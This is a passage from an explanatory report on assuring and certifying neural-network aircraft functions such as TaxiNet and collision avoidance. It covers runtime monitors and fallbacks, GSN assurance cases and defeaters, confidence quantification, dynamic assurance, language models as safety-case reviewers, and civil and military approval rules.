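The network resolved 98% of more than 10,000 random simulated conflicts. Osipychev and colleagues consider the remaining 2% too many for a stand-alone system and call for a safety layer. But in most of the failures, the aircraft started so close together that the conflict may have been unavoidable. If so, those starting states lie outside the enforceable set, and no fallback could have helped. One aircraft would have had to detect the other sooner.

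*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes the safety layer that Collins built. A conventional backup planner produces its own route alongside the network's. The safety software predicts the aircraft's path on each route and the other aircraft's path, then checks whether the two aircraft would stay far enough apart. A selector then chooses a route. The demonstration cases included a moving storm cell and a deliberately defective network, but Cofer gives no success rates for them.

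Using Marabou, a verifier for neural networks, Collins and Boeing researchers proved that the network always turns away from an aircraft flying in the same direction when it is dangerously close, at less than 2,750 metres. They also found that the network does not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance, a defect the safety layer would have to catch. An engineer could use the second result to decide which encounters to test the safety layer on most heavily.

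The fallback needs far more room in the air than on the ground. Suppose two aircraft approach head-on, each at 70 metres per second, and one makes a 90-degree turn at 3 degrees per second. In the 30 seconds this takes, the other aircraft covers 2.1 kilometres and the turning aircraft moves another 1.3 kilometres towards it. The two therefore close about 3.4 kilometres during the turn, and each second of delay before it starts adds another 140 metres.

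The calculation also assumes that the other aircraft holds its course, as it did in the network's training. If its pilot turns the same way, the backup route may no longer be safe. An aircraft braking to avoid the runway edge doesn't face this problem, because the edge doesn't move.

Fallbacks can conflict with each other too. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Dunlap, Rowanhill and colleagues, 2022) studies a neural-network autopilot for formation flight, with one safeguard to prevent collisions and another to keep the aircraft inside a permitted area. Near the boundary, the best turn for avoiding a collision could take the aircraft outside that area. ASTM requires a clear order of priority for such cases, but Nagarajan and colleagues say choosing between several monitors and fallbacks needs more research.

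Sometimes the safest fallback is to sacrifice the aircraft. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German cargo drone that flies over unpopulated land. If it leaves its permitted area, the safety system ends the flight before the drone can reach a populated area. This fallback would be unacceptable with passengers on board.

### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The best evidence from operational use comes from a system whose untrusted component is a human pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service on US Air Force F-16s in 2014. Fast-jet pilots sometimes lose consciousness in tight turns, become disoriented or concentrate too hard on a target, and fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. ASTM uses ground-collision avoidance as a worked example of runtime assurance.

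Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes software that continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, the software rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. By design, this handover happens at the last instant, and the pilot can override it. Air Combat Command, the Air Force's main fighter command, requires the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision, because an unwanted pull-up could itself be dangerous or lead pilots to distrust the system.

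Before the system entered service, a test team completed 141 flight hours and about 1,600 automatic recoveries, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Even if every recovery succeeded, the number of recoveries alone would support only the claim that the failure rate was below about 0.2% in the conditions tested.

Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 pilot deaths in ground collisions. These saves are strong evidence that a monitor and a simple fallback can protect an aircraft from a controller that nobody can verify. They are less useful for estimating a failure rate, because Lockheed Martin does not report how often the system activated needlessly or failed to prevent a crash.

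Other fleets are adopting Auto GCAS. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports plans for the Navy's Super Hornets and Growlers. Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026), an Israeli news report from 2 December, covers an order for Israel's F-16s.

Auto GCAS has some advantages that a taxiing or collision-avoidance network would lack. The ground doesn't move, engineers have mapped it in advance, and the same pull-up works almost everywhere. Extending the idea to mid-air collisions has been much harder. AFRL reports that the Air Force lost an average of one F-16 a year to these collisions. The laboratory successfully flight-tested a combined ground and air system in 2017 but could not put it into service, because it had no suitable encrypted data link fast enough to share each aircraft's position with the others.

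## Building, reviewing and updating the assurance case

Proofs, simulated runs and runtime monitors each support part of the claim that an aircraft will taxi safely. An assurance case sets out how they combine to support the whole claim, so that a reviewer who did none of the work can judge whether they are enough. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that an air traffic control system's safety case can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents.

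Engineers often draw the reasoning as a diagram, most commonly in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has a shape for each type of element. A goal, drawn as a rectangle, is a claim. A strategy, drawn as a parallelogram, explains how smaller goals combine to establish a larger one. A solution, drawn as a circle, is an item of evidence. Other shapes hold the context in which a goal applies and the assumptions behind it. A hollow diamond under a goal means that the argument for it is incomplete.

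### A short argument for TaxiNet

The argument below combines proof, simulation and monitoring to support the claim that an aircraft steered by TaxiNet will stay on the runway. The figures are illustrative, although *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* uses the same example target of one runway excursion in a million taxi operations.

| Label | Element | Content | Attached to |
|---|---|---|---|
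| G1 | Goal | The aircraft leaves the side of the runway on at most one run in a million | – |
| C1 | Context | Dry runway 20 metres wide, daylight, speed up to 5 metres per second | G1 |
| S1 | Strategy | Show that the network rarely steers the aircraft far off the centreline, and that a monitor nearly always stops it in time when this happens | G1 |
| G2 | Goal | The network takes the aircraft more than 5 metres from the centreline on at most one run in 100 | S1 |
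| Sn1 | Solution | Proof that the network steers towards the centreline for every image a generator can draw | G2 |
| Sn2 | Solution | 4,000 simulated runs, 20 of which went beyond 5 metres | G2 |
| G3 | Goal | When the aircraft goes beyond 5 metres, the monitor and brakes fail to keep it on the runway at most once in 10,000 times | S1 |
| A1 | Assumption | The monitor's position estimate is within 2 metres, and the brakes achieve 1 m/s² | G3 |
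| Sn3 | Solution | Proof that, under A1, braking at 5 metres stops the aircraft before the edge | G3 |
| Sn4 | Solution | Test records for the brakes and the position sensor | G3 |

If G2 and G3 are both true, the risk on any run is at most 0.01 × 0.0001, or one in a million, so G1 follows. Simulation gives a failure rate for G2, which a proof about generated images cannot do. The proof in Sn3 covers every case its assumptions allow, and the tests in Sn4 show whether those assumptions are realistic.

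### How a reviewer attacks the argument

Under the GSN standard, reviewers first make sure they understand the argument. They then look for structural faults, such as circular reasoning or a goal without evidence, and check that the wording is complete and unambiguous. They try to defeat the argument only after these checks. Yu and colleagues note that reviewers who have to extract an argument from hundreds of pages may check its presentation more than its content.

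A counter-argument that reviewers raise is called a defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a record of the aircraft leaving the runway. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence does not support the claim, even if the claim is true. The TaxiNet argument is open to at least three undercutting defeaters.

The braking distance in Sn3 is correct only if the aircraft points no more than 10 degrees away from the centreline, and neither C1 nor A1 states this assumption. At 20 degrees, the monitor would have to act 2 metres from the centreline instead of 5. The engineers could add the 10-degree limit to A1 and monitor it, or make the trigger distance depend on the heading.

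Some of the evidence may also be about a different network. Suppose the engineers took Sn1 from the proof by Katz and colleagues and Sn2 from the simulations by Fremont and colleagues. The proof would then cover the small research network, while the simulations would cover Boeing's full-sized one. Both networks are called TaxiNet, so a reviewer who checked only the name would miss the mismatch.

The most damaging defeater is a shared cause of failure. Suppose the monitor finds the centreline with the same camera as the network, and sun glare hides the markings on one run in 10,000. The network and the monitor then fail together, and the aircraft could leave the runway 100 times as often as the target allows. G3 allows for this in principle, because it refers to occasions when the network has already gone wrong. But if the engineers tested the position sensor only in good visibility, Sn4 contains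 no evidence about those occasions. Sn1 and Sn2 have a similar weakness if their images come from the same flight simulator, because a fault in how it draws the runway would affect both.

### Recording doubts in Assurance 2.0

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) summarises a method that requires this kind of attack as part of writing the case. Robin Bloomfield works at City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby at the research institute SRI. Their report supports ANSR, the DARPA programme that followed Assured Autonomy.

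In Assurance 2.0, assessors first check that the argument is logically sound. They then look for defeaters, record each one in the case, and either refute it or accept it as a residual doubt after showing that the risk is negligible. They aim for indefeasibility, which means that no credible new information would change the assessment. This is hard to achieve for a machine in an open environment, where nobody can list every hazard, so the result depends heavily on how willing the assessors are to call a remaining doubt negligible.

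The method also makes two weak points easier to see. Each step in the argument can have a sideclaim, which states the conditions that make the step valid. For S1, the sideclaim would be that the tests of the monitor cover the conditions in which the network fails. A reviewer could hardly overlook the shared camera if the engineers had to argue for this sideclaim separately.

Assessors also distinguish the evidence from what it is meant to show. In Sn2, 20 of 4,000 simulated runs went beyond 5 metres. This is meant to show that the real aircraft will do so on at most one run in 100. The result supports that claim only if the simulator is realistic enough, which the case has to justify.

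### Putting a number on confidence

Once the argument has passed these checks, Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors estimate their confidence in it numerically. Confidence is the subjective probability that a claim is true, and doubt is 1 minus confidence. The calculation depends on how the supporting claims relate to each other.

| Relation between the supporting claims | Taxiing example | Confidence in the main claim |
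|---|---|---|
| Independent support for the same claim | A proof and track tests of the same network | 1 minus the product of the doubts |
| Separate conditions that together cover everything | Morning, midday and late afternoon | Average, weighted by each condition's share of the risk |
| One item adds nothing to the other | A second test set that repeats part of the first | The higher of the two |
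| Steps that must all succeed | The monitor raises an alarm, the switch acts, the brakes work | At least 1 minus the sum of the doubts |

In their example, testing gives assessors 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and automated analysis of the code gives them 90%. If the two methods are independent, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, and confidence rises to 99.5%. Independence matters more when confidence is low. Two items that each give 49% confidence combine to give 74% if they are independent, but if independence can't be assumed, the figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%.

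The assessors then multiply the result by their confidence in the sideclaim that the two methods are diverse enough. If that confidence is 90%, the result falls from 99.5% to just under 90%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone. The multiplication treats all the evidence as worthless if the sideclaim is false, even though the test results would still count if the only problem were that the methods overlapped.

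In earlier work at NASA's Langley Research Center, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 numerical methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They found that nine of the methods each gave implausible results in some cases. The published papers on two of the other three contained no worked example to reproduce, and the example for the third was unsuitable for building a counterexample.

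One common fault was that strong evidence in one part of a case could hide missing or contrary evidence in another. For example, if a case covers 21 hazards, and assessors are 99% confident about 20 of them but have no evidence about the last, their average confidence is still 94%.

The answer could also depend on how engineers divided the hazards. With two hazards, one at 99% and one at 50%, the average is 74.5%. If the engineers split the first into nine smaller hazards, each at 99%, the average rises to 94.1%, even though the aircraft has not changed.

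Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids these counterexamples. Assessors must resolve unfinished claims before they calculate anything, so they would never calculate a figure for the case with the missing evidence. They also weight each hazard by its share of the risk, and splitting a hazard splits its weight too. This seems right, but a weak claim can still have little effect on a weighted average. If the last of the 21 hazards had 50% confidence instead of none, and all had equal weight, the result would be 96.7%. A reviewer should therefore look at the lowest figure as well as the average.

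Graydon and Holloway's other objection was that hardly anyone had tested whether the numbers were trustworthy. They found one experiment, in which 31 master's students judged short arguments on a five-point scale. When the same student judged the same argument twice, the answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 points, depending on the type of argument. The answers from the method being tested differed from the students' by about as much. But the researchers had used the same data to set the method's parameters, and nobody knew whether the students' judgements were right. In a survey about another method, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate and the other eight were neutral, but the survey measured only their expectations.

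Bloomfield and Rushby answer this partly by claiming less for numbers, which they treat as an extra tool for deciding where more evidence would be worth gathering. They no longer recommend their own earlier formulas for general use because these gave very low confidence for almost any large argument. They also point out that words can mislead as badly as numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. As an example of numbers misleading, they cite the Challenger disaster, in which managers relied on risk figures that left out engineers' serious concerns. None of this shows that assessors who calculate confidence make better decisions about releasing a system, and only controlled experiments or historical studies could settle that.

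### The Nimrod inquiry and confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Critics argue that safety cases encourage it, because the author starts with the conclusion that the system is safe and then collects support.

The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. One caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, even though the aircraft had a safety case. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) reports that Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it had missed the key dangers. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes the underlying problem as a paperwork culture, in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system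 is safe and little time making it safe.

According to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, the Haddon-Cave inquiry proposed keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", writing them in-house and making them short and easy to understand.

In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a 2014 email discussion among safety engineers, Nancy Leveson of MIT went further, arguing that reviewers suffer from the same bias as authors and that judging each argument individually would require an impractical level of expertise from regulators. She preferred prescriptive rules based on past experience. Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld asked in the same discussion why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs do not suffer badly from this bias.

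Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, safety-case researchers from York, argue that some objections to safety cases rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write them only at the end of development, but they accept that the risk of confirmation bias is credible. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) cites research suggesting that it may be impossible to produce a safety case without this bias.

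Graydon and Holloway recount that Britain moved towards safety cases after a 1970s committee found that detailed prescriptive rules encouraged people to comply without thinking and were often out of date almost as soon as they took effect. Machine learning makes the problems with such rules worse, because engineers have little experience of accidents to draw on when writing rules for a network like TaxiNet.

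Accident records provide poor evidence for or against safety cases. Wilkinson, in *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, reviews a paper in which Leveson states that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates, which Wilkinson calls a bold statement. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, asserts that recurring major accidents in the North Sea ceased after safety cases became compulsory there. But offshore drilling may be more dangerous than the industries in Leveson's comparison, and other safety measures may have changed in the North Sea at the same time. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not established whether most safety activities are effective or worth their cost, and this also applies to the alternatives to safety cases.

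A practical response is to assign some reviewers to argue that the system is unsafe. Requiring authors to record defeaters has the same aim, although an author who believes in the system may record only those that are easy to refute.

### Cases that change during operation

A conventional safety case describes the aircraft as it was on the day of approval. DARPA wanted dynamic assurance cases, which software re-evaluates during operation. AdvoCATE, a tool from NASA's Ames Research Center, implements them, and *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) describes how the tool works for TaxiNet and other systems.

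Engineers attach a condition to an item of evidence, which makes it conditional evidence in DARPA's sense. One example condition is that a signal has arrived in each of the last three time steps. Another is that a measure of how unfamiliar the network's inputs are stays below 20. The software colours the evidence green while the condition holds, orange if the evidence's status is uncertain, and red if there is little or no confidence in it.

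The colour of each higher goal then depends on the colours of the goals below it. A goal is green only if all the goals below it are green. Under a strict rule, one red goal makes its parent red, while under a permissive rule, the parent turns red only if none of the goals below it is green.

Suppose low sun makes the camera images unfamiliar, so that G2 turns red while G3 stays green. The strict rule turns G1 red, but the permissive rule does not, because the monitor and brakes still work. The strict rule is right for this argument because the one-in-a-million figure depends on both G2 and G3. Without G2, only the monitor and brakes protect the aircraft, and the risk on that run could be as high as one in 10,000, so the aircraft should slow down or stop.

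Choosing which conditions to monitor is a safety decision, because an unmonitored assumption can fail without changing any colour. In *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy therefore derive the list of monitors from the safety argument.

During a run, the software changes only the status of claims. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* recommends changing the argument itself only between missions, because the argument's main purpose is to convince people. Denney and colleagues add that an argument was originally wrong if experience in service forces engineers to rewrite it.

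### Updating the risk from operating records

Slow changes are harder to notice than a sensor failure. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* describes "practical drift", in which operators gradually relax safety measures to improve performance. For example, they might let TaxiNet keep control a little longer before the fallback takes over, so that aircraft clear the runway sooner. If nothing bad happens, they may relax the limit again, even though each change raises the risk.

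Counting runway excursions would not reveal this in time, because an event with a target of one in a million is too rare. Engineers can count earlier events instead, such as runs that go beyond 5 metres. If they saw $m$ events in $N$ earlier runs, and then see $t$ more in the next $k$ runs, Denney and colleagues revise the estimate to

$$p' = \frac{m+t}{N+k}$$

whenever $t$ exceeds the number expected. Suppose there were 10 events in the first 1,000 runs, a rate of 1%. The next 200 runs should produce two. If they produce five, the new estimate is 15/1,200, or 1.25%. Combined with the one-in-10,000 figure in G3, that puts the risk at 1.25 in a million, which is above the target, and operation has to stop. If the new figure had stayed below the target, the engineers could have improved the monitor or brakes, or accepted the extra risk.

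The rule needs a margin, because without one it would often ground a fleet that was working exactly as designed. Even if the true rate is still exactly 1%, 200 runs will produce three or more events about a third of the time, and three are enough to push this example over its target.

### Results from the taxiing aircraft

*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* reports results from this work under DARPA's programme. Its model uses the camera images, the network's estimates and a check for unusual images to estimate the probability that the aircraft is actually within 2 metres of the centreline. It also forecasts the aircraft's position about two seconds ahead. In one example, the model gave a probability of about 95% that the aircraft was within the limit. That figure applies to a single moment, so it is not the probability that the whole run is safe.

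The team treated the claim as false once the model's confidence that the aircraft was outside the limit reached 30%. They used engineering judgement to choose this threshold, balancing the risk of leaving the runway against unnecessary stops. They then tested the model in simulated conditions that had not been used to train either the model or the networks.

| Network's training images | Test conditions | Violations the network's own estimates revealed | Violations the model detected | Safe positions the model wrongly flagged |
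|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon, clear and overcast | Overcast, 7.30 am | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| Clear weather only | Clear, 11.45 am | 20% | 80% | 2% |
| Clear weather only | Overcast, 12.15 pm | 1% | 99% | 20% |

The last row is the strongest evidence for the approach. The network failed to report 99% of the violations, while the model detected nearly all of them. The model would also often have stopped the aircraft when it was safely near the centreline, but a network that performs so badly should not be steering in those conditions.

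However, the model depends on the same camera as the network. The team also built the model from about 37,000 simulated images of the same kinds of environment, and was only "cautiously optimistic" that it represents the system reasonably well.

### An inspection robot and automatic updates

Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, automated a different part of the work. Their example is a robot that visits four points in a nuclear storage facility and measures radiation at each. It slows down when the reading passes a warning level and stops when it reaches a critical level.

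The team wrote a mathematical model of the robot and a list of properties to check. Whenever an engineer saves a change to the list, the team's software runs PRISM, which calculates the probabilities of events in such models. The software then rebuilds the argument in AdvoCATE's format, with one goal for each property and the new result as its evidence. This prevents copying errors and keeps the argument consistent with the analysis.

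Much of the process is still manual. Engineers have to link the results from a second verification tool and insert the labels that connect claims to monitors. The team has built only the part for use before deployment, and the robot has no learned component yet.

A person also has to check what the software produces, as one of the published properties shows. This property is supposed to guarantee that critical radiation always makes the robot enter its emergency mode, but its formula requires every mission to eventually encounter critical radiation and enter that mode. In the team's own model, a mission has less than an 8% chance of encountering critical radiation, so the formula is false even if the robot always responds correctly. Software can repeat the check after every change, but it cannot detect that the formula does not match the sentence beside it.

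For TaxiNet, the work might divide as follows.

| Change | What software can do | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A signal drops out or the images become unfamiliar | Withdraw the affected claim and slow or stop the aircraft | Afterwards, whether to change the operating context |
| An event occurs more often than predicted | Recalculate the risk and stop operation if it exceeds the target | Whether the increase is due to chance, and whether to redesign or accept it |
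| Engineers retrain the network | Mark all evidence about the old version as out of date and rerun tests and proofs | Whether the new results are good enough and the old monitor limits still suit the network |
| An incident matches no listed hazard | Record it and suspend operation | What the hazard is, and which requirements and arguments have to change |

In the TaxiNet argument, retraining the network invalidates Sn1 and Sn2, because they describe the old network. Sn3 still holds, because the braking proof does not depend on the network. Sn4 holds only in part, because the new network may go wrong in conditions where nobody has tested the position sensor.

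All this assumes the operator knows when the network has changed. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many applications rely on a language model that another company may update without notice.

### Language models as reviewers

Yu and colleagues tested whether language models could review assurance cases. They gave four models four existing cases, including one for part of a self-driving system and one for a pain-relief pump. The models reviewed each case against the four steps in the GSN standard, using three styles of instruction and repeating each review five times, which produced 960 reviews. One of the researchers then rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) for how informative, coherent and useful it was.

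| Model | Overall rating, plain instructions | Overall rating, with detailed steps and an example | Usefulness, with detailed steps and an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.92 | 1.95 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.07 | 2.19 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o | 3.59 | 2.49 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.32 | 2.53 | 3.6 |

Detailed instructions helped every model, but the reviews were still more informative than useful. The models also disagreed about the quality of the cases. Their agreement ranged from -0.16 to 0.15, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

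The pump's safety case mistakenly uses the label G3 for two goals, one about giving too much of the drug and one about giving too little. Only the goal about giving too much lacks evidence. In one review, DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported the missing evidence, while Gemini wrongly reported that both goals lacked it. GPT-4.1 found all five duplicated labels in the case in one of its reviews.

All four models sometimes reported problems that did not exist, overlooked goals that had no evidence, and missed duplicated labels, although they consistently found at least half of the duplicates. A short conventional program would find every duplicate, so a language model is a poor choice for that task.

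The study gives no overall error rate because it had no agreed list of the faults in each case to compare the reviews with. It therefore does not show how many serious flaws the models would miss or how many false alarms a human reviewer would have to check. Researchers could measure both by planting known faults in a sound case, such as evidence from the wrong version of a network, and counting the faults each model missed and the false alarms it raised. The four models are also well over a year old, so their ratings are a poor guide to what current models can do.

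There is even less evidence about how well language models draft assurance cases. Yu and colleagues describe several projects that used OpenAI's GPT-4 models to write safety cases, often by filling in standard argument patterns. They also cite a 2025 review by Graydon and Lehman, which concluded that more research is needed to establish whether language models can do assurance work. A fluent draft could make confirmation bias worse, since a model asked to argue that an aircraft is safe will usually produce a plausible argument whether or not the aircraft is safe.

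## Seeking certification and military approval

An aircraft needs official approval to operate, even when a sound assurance case justifies confidence in it. A civil aircraft must be certified, which means a regulator finds that it meets the rules. In military acceptance, a commander or another responsible official decides to accept the remaining risk, usually because the system's benefits are worth it.

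These judgements can differ. A taxiing aircraft with an excellent safety case could fail certification because no accepted rule covers its neural network. An air force might accept a one-in-1,000 chance of losing an unmanned aircraft on each wartime mission, but no civil regulator would accept that risk for an airliner.

### Why the main software standard does not fit neural networks

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept DO-178C, called ED-12C in Europe, as the standard for aircraft software. Its requirements depend on the worst effect a failure could have. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and levels B, C and D are for hazardous, major and minor effects.

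Under DO-178C, developers break each requirement into more detailed ones, then link those to the code that implements them and the tests that check it. The links help reviewers find missing functions, as well as code that no requirement calls for and that may do something nobody intended. If an aircraft must slow down when it is more than 5 metres from the centreline, a reviewer can find the line of code that compares the offset with 5. No line of code makes TaxiNet recognise worn paint, because the network's learned behaviour depends on numbers set during training. The program that runs the network only multiplies, adds and replaces negative numbers with zero.

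Developers also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code their tests have run. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also produce both outcomes of every decision, and at level A they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the decision's outcome. Suppose the software slows the aircraft if its offset exceeds 5 metres or its heading error exceeds 10 degrees. If no test includes a large heading error, developers will find the gap when they measure coverage at level A.

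Code coverage does not measure what a neural network has learned. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can achieve 100% coverage, because every input passes through the whole network. If engineers replaced TaxiNet's trained weights with random ones, the same image would still run every line of code, but the steering commands would be meaningless. Coverage can still help engineers find programming errors in the code that runs the network.

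SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) describes industry concerns about the existing standards. The FAA's page on machine learning, *Technical Discipline*, likewise states that assuring machine-learning systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

### A new standard, still in draft

SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to fill this gap. Its standard, ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, adds a layer between the requirements for the whole aircraft system and the existing software and hardware standards. This layer covers the machine-learning model's requirements, data, training and verification. DO-178C still applies to the program that runs the finished model. Developers must also check that the model performs as well on the aircraft's computer as it did after training,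 which they can do only after putting the parts together.

The standard is late. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE to the FAA, gave a target of June 2026 and reported about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. EUROCAE's page for the committee, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft and now gives a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting documents on example uses and reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

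The first edition will also be limited to models that developers train in advance on labelled data and then freeze, and it will go only up to level C. Boeing's collision-avoidance network, which learned by trial and error, would fall outside its scope. So would TaxiNet, if the safety assessment found that a steering error could have hazardous or catastrophic effects. The committee left human factors and information security to separate documents.

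### Two regulators with different methods

EASA wants general guidance in place before it approves many applications, while the FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, argue for a common process. Without one, their companies might have to prepare two sets of evidence for the same product.

EASA's guidance centres on learning assurance, which is systematic work to find and correct errors in the learning process and to show that the model performs well enough on new inputs. One objective is for applicants to provide a measurable bound on how much worse the model could perform on unseen data. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will initially exclude machine learning from level A and B components. It also won't lower a network's level simply because the network is a small part of a larger system. A runtime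 monitor of the kind in ASTM F3269 might therefore make an aircraft safer without reducing the evidence its manufacturer must supply for the network.

The FAA uses "issue papers" to agree with an applicant on how to show that an unusual design meets existing rules. Collins Aerospace obtained one for a neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, and pilots can ignore its recommendations, so the function is only level D. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, its data and its training, and supplied test results. The approved paper settles how to show compliance but does not certify an aircraft that uses the network.

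This was a sensible but easy first case, because engineers can compare the network's outputs with those of the algorithm it replaces. TaxiNet has no such reference for an arbitrary runway image.

The FAA's main concern about the draft standard is that it concentrates on how developers build a model and not on the model they install. Neema had made much the same complaint about traditional standards when DARPA launched Assured Autonomy. The FAA expects requirements and evidence on six characteristics of the finished model:

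- how closely its outputs match the expected outputs in the data;
- how it behaves inside and outside its intended conditions;
- its expected error in use;
- the statistical confidence in its outputs;
- its sensitivity to small changes in the input;
- whether the data cover all valid inputs.

In Julian and colleagues' stress tests, very slightly raising the limit on how much each pixel could change made the small TaxiNet fail, which shows why sensitivity matters. The last item is the hardest for a camera, because nobody can list all valid images of a runway.

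EASA has begun to write rules in response to the European Union's AI Act. It published a proposal in November 2025, which it describes in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that this proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, and that a second will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

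| Guidance | What it covers | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Frozen models trained on labelled data, up to level C | Draft, with publication due by 31 December |
| EASA's first rule proposal | Assurance, human factors and ethics for AI that assists or works with people | Comments closed in March; EASA had still to respond in September |
| EASA's concept paper, proposed issue 3 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation | Published on 3 June |
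| FAA roadmap and issue papers | General principles, with methods agreed for each project | In use, without detailed rules for machine learning |

### A level A argument for a TaxiNet-style network

The FAA has also paid for research into possible level A arguments. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) is a report by a team from GE and is not FAA policy. The team uses the small TaxiNet design in a hypothetical system that lines an aircraft up with the runway centreline after landing. The team assigns the system to level A whether or not a person can override it, because a failure could be catastrophic either way.

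Its argument rests on three "overarching properties", which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative to the usual standards. Intent means that the written requirements capture what people want. Correctness means that the system meets those requirements in foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means that anything in the system beyond the requirements does no unacceptable harm. An applicant can argue for each property with whatever evidence suits the technology, so a neural network does not need a line of code for every requirement.

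The team considers a network trained on 179,327 simulated images from morning, afternoon, night and overcast conditions. On new images, its error score was 2.7 in overcast conditions and 15.7 at night. The score is the sum of the average squared errors in position and heading, so an engineer can't convert it into a distance from the centreline. A safety requirement would need separate limits on the two errors.

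The proposed aircraft has three cameras, on the nose and both wings, and a separate network for each. If all three position estimates disagree for 10 consecutive cycles, the flight management system must announce a failure. This would catch some isolated errors, but low sun could skew all three estimates in the same direction, so that they still agree. The warning takes one second at ten cycles a second, but ten seconds at one cycle a second, the rate at which the simulator recorded the training images. Ten seconds is long enough for even a slowly taxiing aircraft to drift close to the runway's edge.

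The training data also don't match the design. All the images came from a camera on the right wing, so the nose and left-wing networks would need their own images and tests. Paul and colleagues present the system as a research example and leave several basic questions open, including how to estimate a network's failure probability and how to detect its failures in operation. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), another report from FAA-hosted research, also recommends new standards and certification processes. A manufacturer that wanted to use TaxiNet at level A today would have to help develop the approval method.

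### How the US military approves autonomous weapons

Armed forces can approve their own aircraft. Under the US military's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882, only more senior officials can accept greater risks. Autonomous weapons are also subject to a separate policy, Directive 3000.09, which would not apply to an unarmed aircraft just because a neural network steered it along a runway.

The Department of Defense issued its current policy in 2012 and revised it in January 2023 as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but not that a person approve every shot. According to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), the revision clarified which weapons need an extra senior review, once before formal development and again before they enter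 service.

The directive also calls for realistic testing, and for new testing if machine learning changes how a system operates. DoD Manual 5000.101, dated December 2024, covers the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

The policy and the organisations behind it have since changed. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, roughly half its previous size. The office oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The cuts leave less capacity for independent scrutiny as the number of autonomous systems grows, although they do not make any particular test worse. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Hegseth has also created a portfolio manager for unmanned systems who answers directly to the Pentagon's leadership.

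On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a national security memorandum that ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and annual reviews after that (CSIS, *Defining Autonomy*). The deadline was 3 September, so developers now have to check which version applies. Commanders remain personally accountable under the memorandum (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

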